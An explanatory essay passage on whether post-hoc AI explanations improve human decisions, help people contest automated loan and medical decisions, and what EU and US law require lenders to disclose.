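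Some studies have found that explanations help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. When both they and the AI were wrong at first, seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong answer moved them towards the right one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The average effect may be close to zero because explanations help in some conditions and do harm in others.

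Explanations may help more when people also get feedback on whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It compared each combination of person and AI with whichever did better alone. Combinations with explanations but no feedback scored −0.31 standard deviations, with a credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11. Those with both scored +0.30, but the interval was wide, from −0.18 to 0.48.

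A doctor who improves with an AI's help but remains less accurate than the AI gets a negative score here, so a negative score doesn't mean that explanations did harm. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the comparison is correlational. The result still makes sense, because someone who learns that the AI was wrong whenever its heatmap highlighted bones can start to treat such heatmaps as a warning. A loan officer has fewer chances to learn when the AI is wrong, because refusals produce no feedback.

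*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests another condition. A post-hoc explanation is calculated from the model and the case, so it adds no facts about the case. It can help only by drawing attention to something the person had missed or had not known how to use. The paper re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether a text was deceptive, which is difficult. All three types of explanation improved their decisions, but by much less than full use of the information could have. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. Most people can do this without help, and the explanations added little to what they had already noticed.

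*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* adds that people's reliance on AI depends less on whether they get an explanation than on whether they can verify the AI's claim themselves. This fits the medical results. A radiologist can check a map that highlights a suspected tumour by looking at that spot, but has no equally simple way to check a map that highlights half a lung.

### The case for keeping explanations

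Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations, but argue that such explanations still help clinicians judge individual outputs. Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which saliency maps raised radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. The radiologists became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, like the discerning doctor in the table.

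This shows that explanations can help, and Hatherley and colleagues claim little more than that. They admit that researchers need to learn more about when explanations help. They also propose ways to reduce excessive trust, such as making doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own diagnosis, before seeing the AI's. These precautions may work, but a hospital could also use them with a prediction that comes without an explanation.

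Hatherley and colleagues also use a version of the double-standard argument, pointing out that doctors rely on human explanations that can be just as biased. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban post-hoc explanations for being imperfect, but it is less useful to a hospital that already has the AI's prediction and has to choose whether to display a heatmap next to it. The hospital needs to compare doctors who see the heatmap with doctors who don't.

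*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* makes a different case, limited to science. Scientists often care more about the phenomenon a model predicts than about the model, and an explanation can suggest a testable hypothesis about that phenomenon. The paper acknowledges a proof that popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, though methods designed for one particular question can do much better. It therefore treats an explanation as the start of an investigation. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the markers to test what the saliency maps had suggested, but a doctor can't run such an experiment for every patient.

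Buijsman (2026) gives the most ambitious defence of explanations in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Buijsman argues that a model's accuracy doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because a person usually makes the final decision. This is a reply to some philosophers who hold that a black box needs no explanation if it is accurate enough, because good outcomes are what matter. Buijsman accepts their standard for the sake of argument.

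Two of Buijsman's examples show that people can fail to benefit from an accurate AI. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. The recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on the task and clicked on less information, apparently because they trusted it more. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. They scored 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their original answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

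But stubbornness alone can't explain why accuracy fell. If people had switched to the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 points. Unless the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw, they must have switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones. If so, the study is an even better example of people failing to tell good advice from bad.

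Both examples support Buijsman's claim that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. The recruiters put in too little effort, and a bad explanation might have given them another excuse not to read the applications. Buijsman concedes that in most experiments, attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement. But people in these experiments also got no better at predicting the model's outputs, so Buijsman concludes that the explanations never helped them understand the model. If so, we can learn little from the experiments about what a good explanation could do.

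Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin as showing that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. Buijsman cites it among those that found little improvement in reliance and performance. If both are right, participants understood the model better but didn't make much better decisions.

Stronger support for Buijsman comes from a few studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easy to check reduced overreliance. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and continued to after its accuracy dropped. Explanations of puzzle solutions are unusually helpful because readers can follow the steps and see whether they work, which they can't do with an explanation of a credit score.

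### Cheaper ways to find the same faults

Even when explanations expose errors, other methods might find them with less effort. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that developers can detect bias from the distribution of a model's outcomes, without explaining any of them. The study of the American hospital algorithm supports this. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with medical records and found, without using post-hoc explanations, that it underestimated Black patients' needs.

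Developers can also test a dataset before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to a single irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains a shortcut that other models may learn. The researchers found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in a widely available COVID-19 dataset, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Like TCAV, this check can only test properties that someone has already thought of.

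Outcome statistics don't have that limit. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 95% of approved borrowers will repay. Of the next 400 borrowers, about 380 should repay, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 9. If only 340 repay, something is wrong, even if no one can tell what. A bank can get an earlier warning from shift detection, which checks whether new applicants differ from the people in the training data. Like the explanations, this check would have missed the layoffs in the mill town, because only repayments changed there.

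These methods need data that a developer may not have. The bank's figures cover only the people it approved. Krishnan's approach requires records of race or sex, which some lenders don't collect. In the newsgroup experiment, testing the classifiers on web pages would have revealed the fault, but someone had to gather more than 1,600 pages first. The online workers found it with less effort, in a few minutes, from explanations alone.

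DeGrave and colleagues think that testing a model at new hospitals isn't enough, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both data sources. If more men than women in the data have COVID-19, a network can improve its score at any hospital by recognising men. They conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients. But they found this risk by testing whether networks could predict sex, not by reading a saliency map. A hospital could check for it by measuring the model's accuracy among men and women separately.

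Outcome statistics are better at revealing a fault than at identifying its cause, which developers need to know to repair it. The drop in accuracy on the Spanish X-rays might have had several causes, and the maps pointed to the markers. Sometimes the cause is obvious without maps or LIME. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's software, which once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Buijsman expects most faults to be subtler, but admits that even a correct diagnosis may not allow a precise repair, because developers can do little except retrain the model on different data. For the COVID-19 models, DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting X-rays of infected and uninfected patients in the same way. A developer could have reached that conclusion before training by checking where the two sets of images came from.

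## Can the person affected use an explanation to overturn a decision?

A developer who finds a fault can repair the model for everyone. The refused loan applicant only wants the bank to reverse its decision about her. Telling her that she needed $8,000 more income gives her recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. This differs from contesting, which means challenging a past decision as mistaken or wrongful so that someone reviews or reverses it.

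Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the applicant believes. If she follows recourse advice, she accepts that the bank judged her correctly, and hopes that earning more will make her able to repay the loan and change the bank's decision. If she contests the refusal, she claims that she would have repaid the loan even without earning more, and wants the bank to correct its decision.

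The two aims also require different information. Huang and Grote point out that an explanation meant for recourse has to mention things a person can change, such as debt, whereas the features that make a decision suspect, such as race or age, are usually ones they can't. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both aims.

Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. Evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough for a review, and they define contestability by this lower standard, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues mostly ask what would justify a reversal. This difference partly explains why the two groups reach different conclusions.

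### Correct by the bank's own standards

Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions a bank might make about the same person. Let *y* be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with her features *x* repays, and let τ be the probability the bank requires.

- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if *y* = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if *p*(*x*) > τ.
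- The actual decision is to approve her if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the data the bank holds about her, which may contain mistakes.

Judging the decision "normatively" here means judging it against the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is good. This is a weaker sense of the word than in "normative reason".

The applicant in the port shows how the three can differ. The bank requires a 90% chance of repayment. In the port, 95% of people like her would repay, compared with 70% in the mill town. Suppose that equal numbers of such people apply in each town, and that she would repay.

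| | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Approve | She would repay |
| Epistemically correct, given income, debt and years in job | Refuse | 82.5% of similar people in the two towns would repay |
| Epistemically correct, given her town as well | Approve | 95% of similar people in the port would repay |
| Actual | Refuse | The formula gives her 42 points |

The bank can truthfully say that the refusal was correct given the information its formula uses, but the applicant is also right that slightly more information shows it was wrong.

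From these definitions Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest:

1. **Normative contestability:** the bank has refused someone who would repay, or approved someone who wouldn't.
2. **Epistemic contestability:** the decision differs from the one that the person's true features warrant.
3. **Somewhere contestability:** the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about some real or imaginary person with similar features.
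4. **Somewhere inaccuracy:** the model's estimate is wrong for someone similar, even if this changes no decision.

Only the first two give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. The first is often impossible to establish in time, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In an extreme case, an applicant might win the lottery and repay even though all the evidence had pointed to default.

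Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out disputes about the bank's aims. An applicant who thinks that requiring 90% is unfair has an ethical complaint, which the paper's levels don't measure. Leaving these disputes out keeps the argument modest, since the bank has only to follow its own policy.

### Why a counterfactual proves an error only nearby

Many writers have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions by revealing something that clashes with common sense, as Selbst and Barocas described. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model trained on German credit records refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. By common sense, two such similar applicants should get the same decision.

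They prove that if this rule is sound for the two applicants, the model has made an epistemically incorrect decision somewhere in the neighbourhood. The correct decision is then the same for both applicants, but the actual decisions differ, so exactly one of them is wrong. But the wrong one may be the approval. The following numbers, adapted from their counterexample, show how this can happen at a bank that requires a 50% chance of repayment.

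| | The applicant | The similar applicant |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of repaying | 20% | 26% |
| Model's estimate | 40% | 52% |
| Actual decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The applicant has found a real error in the model, but correcting it would not get her a loan, only take away the other person's.

Other explanation methods have similar limits. LIME may give an input a coefficient with the wrong sign, such as one that favours people who ask to borrow more. If LIME fits the model closely enough, this proves only that the model's estimate for some nearby case is wrong. Anchors finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. If those conditions overlap enough with a sound rule that requires the opposite decision, they can prove that the model's decision in some nearby case is wrong.

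These theorems limit what an explanation can prove, but evidence short of proof may still matter. If exactly one of two decisions is wrong and nothing else suggests which, there is a roughly even chance that the refusal is the wrong one. Under Huang and Grote's lower standard, that should be enough to trigger a review.

Showing that the rule about similar cases applies is harder. Every threshold separates some people who are almost identical. The loan formula refuses an applicant with 49.9 points and approves one with 50, so "with $100 more income you would have qualified" can be true without revealing any error. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently. To know that the rule applies to her and someone almost identical, an applicant would have to know that their true chances of repaying are on the same side of the bank's threshold.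 The bank's repayment records might show this, but the counterfactual doesn't. The German case looks more suspicious than most because the change went in the wrong direction, with a larger loan turning a refusal into an approval.

### Wrong data about the applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that the bank used wrong data. Suppose the refused applicant had paid off $5,000 before she applied, but the bank's records still showed a debt of $15,000. With the correct figure, her score is 60 − 20 + 12 = 52, and the formula approves her.

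This argument assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions when it has the right data. Few models are that good, but the bank can't easily object, because denying that 52 points should get her the loan would mean doubting a model it trusts for everyone else.

A counterfactual may not reveal a mistake in the data. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because it recorded her $10,000 debt as $15,000. "You needed $8,000 more income" doesn't mention debt. "You needed $4,000 less debt" does, but could mislead her into paying off another $4,000. She would learn that something was wrong only if the explanation gave the total, such as "We would have approved you with a debt of $11,000", because she knows she owes $10,000.

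Huang and Grote make the same point with the example of Aisha, a first-time home buyer. A bank's automated system refuses her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but it has the ratio wrong. The cause might be a clerical error, an outdated record or a mistake in the formula. She would notice the error if the bank told her that it accepts any ratio below a certain figure and she could work out that hers was already lower. But errors like this are more or less random, so the bank can't choose in advance the counterfactual that will expose them. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show her its record, ask her to check it and run the application again, which is cheaper than an explanation and more likely to work.

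Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her enter different data and see the model's output, which they call what-if access. She could then check whether correcting the record would change the decision before trying to prove that the record is wrong.

### Facts the model left out

An applicant's data can be accurate and still omit something important. Freiesleben and colleagues use the example of a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. The student can produce early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history, which the professor can consider but a model can't if it has no input for them. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if including them would change the epistemically correct decision. The port applicant's town is overruling evidence because including it raises the share of similar people who would repay from 82.5% to 95%.

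The philosophical basis for accepting this evidence is Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support the principle with a theorem that if models are as accurate as their information allows, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

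The theorem holds for a threshold of 50%, at which a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment approves 100 similar applicants, of whom 92 will repay, so eight of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then divides the applicants into two groups of 50, in which 49 and 43 will repay. The bank now refuses the second group, because only 86% of its members would repay. Its wrong decisions rise from eight to 44, because it approves one person who will default and refuses 43 who would have repaid. Yet if it gains $1,000 on each good loan and loses $9,000 on each default, the new evidence doubles its profit from $20,000 to $40,000.

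This doesn't weaken the case of an applicant whose own evidence raises her chance of repaying above 90%, because refusing her would go against the bank's policy. But she has to show that her evidence has this effect, and the bank usually has no model that can estimate it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation in which the applicant has to explain why the new fact matters. The port applicant can easily prove where she lives, but the bank holds the records needed to show that her address is relevant.

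An explanation can help with this kind of challenge by showing which pattern to dispute. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. Huang and Grote think he can argue that he is probably among the 5% of people the model gets wrong.

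Yaojun has undermined the inference from his diet, but the prediction may still be right, because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. His doctor should set aside what the model learned about vegans and ask how likely fatigue is in someone with his condition. The counterfactual gives him good grounds for a review, but judging the prediction requires medical knowledge that he and the model may both lack.

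### Equally good models that disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, in which models equally well supported by the data disagree about the same person. Developers make some choices in training a model for good reasons, but make others, such as its starting values, by convention or at random. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, as Bordt and colleagues' two diabetes models did.

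Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues show what follows:

- If approving her is epistemically correct, 70 of the 100 models are wrong about her.
- If refusing her is epistemically correct, 30 are wrong about her.

Whichever decision is correct, a model picked at random has at least an estimated 30% chance of getting it wrong. In general:

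P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The result holds only if the applicant's data are correct, the bank's model and the 100 others are all random draws from the models that the same development process could have produced, and the bank has no good reason to think that its model is better than the others. The bank could hide the disagreement by choosing only models that agreed with its own, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the sample without regard to the applicant's features. A small sample tends to give too low an estimate. With two models instead of 100, the estimate in this example would average 21%.

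The 30% is a lower bound on how often the bank's procedure would misjudge someone in the applicant's position, before anyone knows which model the bank has picked. It is not a lower bound on the chance that a refusal was wrong. Suppose the models split 30 to 70 on each of 100 applicants, approval is correct for 20 of them, and a randomly chosen model decides each case.

| | Approval is correct | Refusal is correct | Total |
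|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Refused | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The procedure makes 14 + 24 = 38 mistakes, which is more than 30, as the theorem requires. But only 14 of the 70 refusals (20%) are wrong, so the applicant can't tell the bank that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being a mistake.

The applicant can say that her refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for someone to look at her case. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and count multiplicity among the evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision. That seems too strong for a 30–70 split, because reversing the refusal would mean following the minority of models. An approved applicant with the same split would have an equally arbitrary decision, though she would not want to contest it.

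A reviewer would learn more from the models' estimates than from their votes. If all 100 models estimate her chance of repaying at between 89% and 91%, she is a borderline case, and either decision nearly fits the bank's policy. If the estimates range from 60% to 99%, the models are unreliable for people like her, and the bank should look for other evidence before it decides.

Agreement among the models also gives little reassurance. If the bank trained all 100 on income, debt and years in the job, all 100 might output a refusal for the port applicant. The estimated bound would then be zero, even though she would still have overruling evidence.

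### Repeated queries with a case worker

Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual is a poor tool for contesting a decision, but they try to improve the method rather than replace it, by letting people put several questions of their own to the model. Kyle Behm could have asked whether a better result on the personality test would have got him an interview, and then whether being a different race would have. He would not have had to settle for a true but useless answer, such as "you would have got the job if you had a PhD". Letting people choose the questions also makes it harder for a company to show them only the explanations that suit the company.

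But a person may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about a mysterious headache. The patient knows their own habits best but can't tell which ones matter, and a good doctor asks the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest providing a case worker, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. The case worker would know the law, the subject and the results of earlier challenges. A case worker who learned about Behm's diagnosis and his good work record might suggest testing the effect of the personality score. The company could also publish a short document listing the features its model relies on most.

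The number of questions has to be limited, because people can use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. If the bank reports the score each time, an applicant who knows her own score can work out all the weights in the loan formula with only three more questions, each changing one input. A similar formula with 20 inputs would take 20 questions. Complicated models are harder to copy. Yes-or-no answers reveal less than scores, but they also tell the applicant less. Huang and Grote mention research on protecting privacy, which itself requires a limit on questions. A case worker with a limited number of questions has to decide whether to test the most plausible suspicions first or spread the questions across different kinds of features.

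Case workers also cost money, and companies may object to revealing trade secrets. People may also learn to game the model, which would mostly help those who are already well off. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable, but they reply that the main alternatives, such as having independent bodies certify models, give the individual no role.

Their proposal would help an applicant whose data are wrong or whose race affected the decision. It would help the port applicant less, because she could not learn from the model, however often she queried it, how many people in the port repay.

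### What European law gives people

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them and to get meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

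The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained how these rights fit together in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

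The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austrian law could not automatically exclude her right whenever a trade secret was at stake.

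According to the judgment, the Austrian court could find that telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result is a sufficiently transparent and intelligible way to explain profiling like hers. This is close to a counterfactual, so counterfactuals are one acceptable way to explain such a profile if the national court agrees, but the judgment does not require companies to provide them. The press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says only that giving this information "could in particular be appropriate".

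The ruling requires an explanation of what was "actually applied", which amounts to requiring a faithful explanation. It doesn't require the company to show that its criteria were good reasons for refusing CK a €10 contract. The court assumes that understanding a decision helps people contest it, but Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem suggests that a counterfactual often won't help them much, even if it satisfies Article 15.

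Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to the stronger kinds of evidence. Their argument is most convincing for wrong data. The Court of Justice confirmed that people may check whether their data are correct, and the GDPR separately gives them a right to have mistakes corrected. The right to express a point of view lets an applicant present overruling evidence, but it doesn't determine how much weight the bank must give that evidence. The argument is weakest for predictive multiplicity. There it relies largely on a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, which says that organisations should minimise the risk of errors. No ruling discussed here requires a bank to train 100 models and report their decisions.

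Article 22 also leaves out many decisions in which a person has the final say. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include a credit agency's score if a lender draws strongly on it. In July 2026 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by covering systems that assist a human decision-maker. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) gives the example of software that Sweden uses to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. The GDPR's right would not cover this software if a person makes the decision, but Article 86 could. Article 86 entitles people to meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".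 It applies to most uses that the act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness.

The European Union's timetable doesn't clearly settle when people can start using this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the regulation also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

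Article 86 comes a little closer to requiring a justification. The main elements of a decision might include the policy that a loan officer applied and the officer's reasons for following the software's advice. But the bank would only have to state these elements accurately, not show that they justified the refusal. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act says why contesting a decision matters. If the purpose is to correct errors, people need evidence about whether the decision was accurate. But contesting may instead be a way of treating people with respect, in which case a chance to argue with someone who has to respond may matter even when the outcome stays the same.

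### What American lenders must say

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't simply say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

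Such a list is an explanation in the sense used here, because the lender has to name the factors but doesn't have to defend their use or the threshold. Barocas and colleagues, however, compared it to a justification.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives applicants better information for challenging a refusal. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a credit report, it must tell her so and name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. This would help the applicant whose record still showed the $5,000 she had repaid. Neither law gives her a general right to make the lender reconsider, so she may have to correct the report and apply again.

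The notice would help less if her data were correct. The official sample form includes the reason "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which a lender could truthfully give in both the mill town and the port.

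## What could justify an AI decision if explanations do not?

To defend its refusal in the port, the bank needs more than an accurate notice about the applicant's debts. It could point to the model's track record, the policy the model serves, an argument she can assess for herself, or a loan officer who reached the decision without the model. Philosophers have proposed versions of all four. The port applicant is a hard test for them because the bank's policy is to lend when at least 90% of similar borrowers would repay, and it refused her even though 95% of people like her would.

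### A proven track record

In 2021 Durán and Jongsma argued that a doctor can be justified in trusting a recommended chemotherapy dose because the system that recommended it is reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at the dose. They call this view computational reliabilism, after reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. As Buijsman explains, a reliable system in their sense must do well on tests, and experts must also have reason to think that its output bears on the decision. Software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality.

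London reached a similar conclusion about medicine in 2019. Doctors have often used effective treatments long before anyone understood why they worked. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers are still working out how it relieves pain. London thinks that preferring an understandable system to a more accurate one can harm patients, because more of them will go undiagnosed or have tests they don't need.

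Krishnan (2020) considers three reasons for wanting explanations. The first is to justify believing the output, and Krishnan thinks reliability is enough for that. The second is to detect discrimination, which developers can do from outcome statistics. The third is to reconcile a person's judgement with the model's, and Krishnan thinks knowing which features the model used is enough for that. Buijsman doubts the last answer, because showing people the most important features has done little to improve their decisions in experiments.

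A track record is most useful when everyone agrees what counts as success. A tumour detector is right if a biopsy confirms its result. A loan refusal is harder to score, because even a bank that knows each applicant's exact probability of repaying can refuse mostly people who would have repaid. A good record can therefore support the bank's probability estimates, but it can't show that the bank chose the right cutoff for refusing a loan.

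The bank also has to say for whom the probabilities are accurate. Suppose its model predicts that 82.5% of applicants who score 42 will repay. With equal numbers of applicants in the two towns, this is exactly right overall, but 12.5 points too high for the mill town and 12.5 points too low for the port. The applicant can accept that the model has an excellent record and still object that the record averages her with people in a different situation. Dividing the records by town would help her, but the bank could go on dividing them by employer, street or age until each group was too small to have a record, so someone has to decide which divisions matter. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

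The bank may have no repayment records for applicants it refuses. To get them, it would have to lend to some of those applicants. If it chose 100 with a score of 42, half from each town, on average it would make $25,000 in the port and lose $100,000 in the mill town. For a net cost of $75,000, it would learn that about 47 or 48 of the 50 borrowers in the port repay, compared with 35 in the mill town. A large bank might recover that cost from later loans in the port.

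Even a proven record may have little effect on the people who use the model. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people who were told a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. If loan officers respond this weakly to accuracy, the bank needs a record of the officers' decisions as well as the model's predictions.

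A post-hoc explanation can add to a track record, which describes the past, because it may show that the model depends on something that has since changed. Suppose an explanation shows that a long time in the same job raised a mill worker's score. A loan officer who has heard that the mill is about to close will know that past repayments are now a poor guide to whether this worker will repay.

### Does a good system justify a mistaken refusal?

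Buijsman thinks that defenders of reliability implicitly rely on John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, although they don't frame their arguments in terms of justice. An imperfect procedure aims at an outcome defined independently of the procedure, but cannot guarantee it. The standard example is a criminal trial, which should convict the guilty and free the innocent. On Buijsman's account, a trial procedure is just if it does this often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure consistently.

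By the same reasoning, the port refusal would be justified as long as the bank's model is good enough and the bank applied it to everyone, but this confuses whether the bank acted properly in following the model with whether the refusal should stand. A judge who convicts an innocent person after a fair trial is not to blame, but the prisoner is still innocent, and Rawls himself called such a verdict a miscarriage of justice. If DNA evidence later clears the prisoner, the court can't uphold the conviction on the grounds that its error rate is low.

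A good system therefore provisionally supports a decision until someone produces evidence about the particular case. After that, whether the system's quality is enough to defend the decision depends on what went wrong.

| Complaint about the refusal | Is the system's good record an adequate reply? |
|---|---|
| The bank recorded a debt of $15,000, but she owed $10,000 | No, because the record assumes correct data |
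| The formula ignores that she lives in the port | Only until someone shows that repayment differs there |
| She lives in the mill town and is one of the 70% who would repay | Yes, if nothing known about her sets her apart from the other 30% |
| A required repayment rate of 90% is too strict | No, because the complaint is not about accuracy |

Reliability handles the third row better than the others. Lenders can't predict repayment perfectly, so they will refuse some people who would have repaid, and no explanation or review could have prevented this. The refused borrower has lost something, but she can't point to anything the bank should have done differently under its policy.

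The comparison with trials also sets a higher standard than most automated decisions meet. Courts avoid many mistakes because defendants have lawyers and can present evidence, and higher courts correct some of the mistakes that remain. A bank that offers no review can't claim the legitimacy of a procedure that includes appeals. Courts would also rather free several guilty people than convict one innocent person, whereas the bank refuses roughly nine people who would repay for every one who would default just below its threshold. That may be acceptable for a credit card, but it is harder to defend for a loan that would keep someone's business open.

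### Justifying the system

Babic and colleagues ask for more than reliability. They propose that using an AI system is justified if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. This justification can concern the process, the outcomes or both, and they leave open which moral theory it should draw on. They think people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and justifiable in this sense.

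The bank's refusals in the two towns look very different by this standard. The table shows what happens when the bank refuses 100 people who score 42.

| | Mill town | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Refused people who would have repaid | 70 | 95 |
| Refused people who would have defaulted | 30 | 5 |
| Effect on the bank | Avoids losing $200,000 | Misses a gain of $50,000 |

In the mill town, the refusals protect the bank and keep 30 people out of a debt they can't repay, but they also deny loans to 70 people who could repay. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is fair. In the port, the refusals leave the bank and almost all the applicants worse off, so it is hard to think of a moral theory that would support them. The applicant has a strong complaint there, and so does everyone like her. This approach would give her a much weaker complaint if her only problem were a wrong debt figure,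 because one mistaken record barely changes the overall distribution.

She can make this complaint only if someone publishes the figures. In 2021 Loi, Ferrario and Viganò proposed a standard they call design publicity. As Buijsman describes it, an organisation should say what its system is for, how it translated that goal into technical specifications, and how well the system achieves the goal. The organisation doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings. The bank would publish its 90% policy and its repayment rates, but this would help the port applicant only if the bank listed the rates by town.

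Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, makes a more political proposal for governments. Pamuk distinguishes five things that a government might justify:

1. the decision about one person
2. the rule or algorithm behind it
3. the choice of what the system should optimise
4. how, and how well, the developers trained it to do that
5. its effects on relations between people and on who gains and loses

Counterfactuals and other technical explanations concern the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three publicly by appealing to values that citizens can understand and dispute, and calls this a system-level justification.

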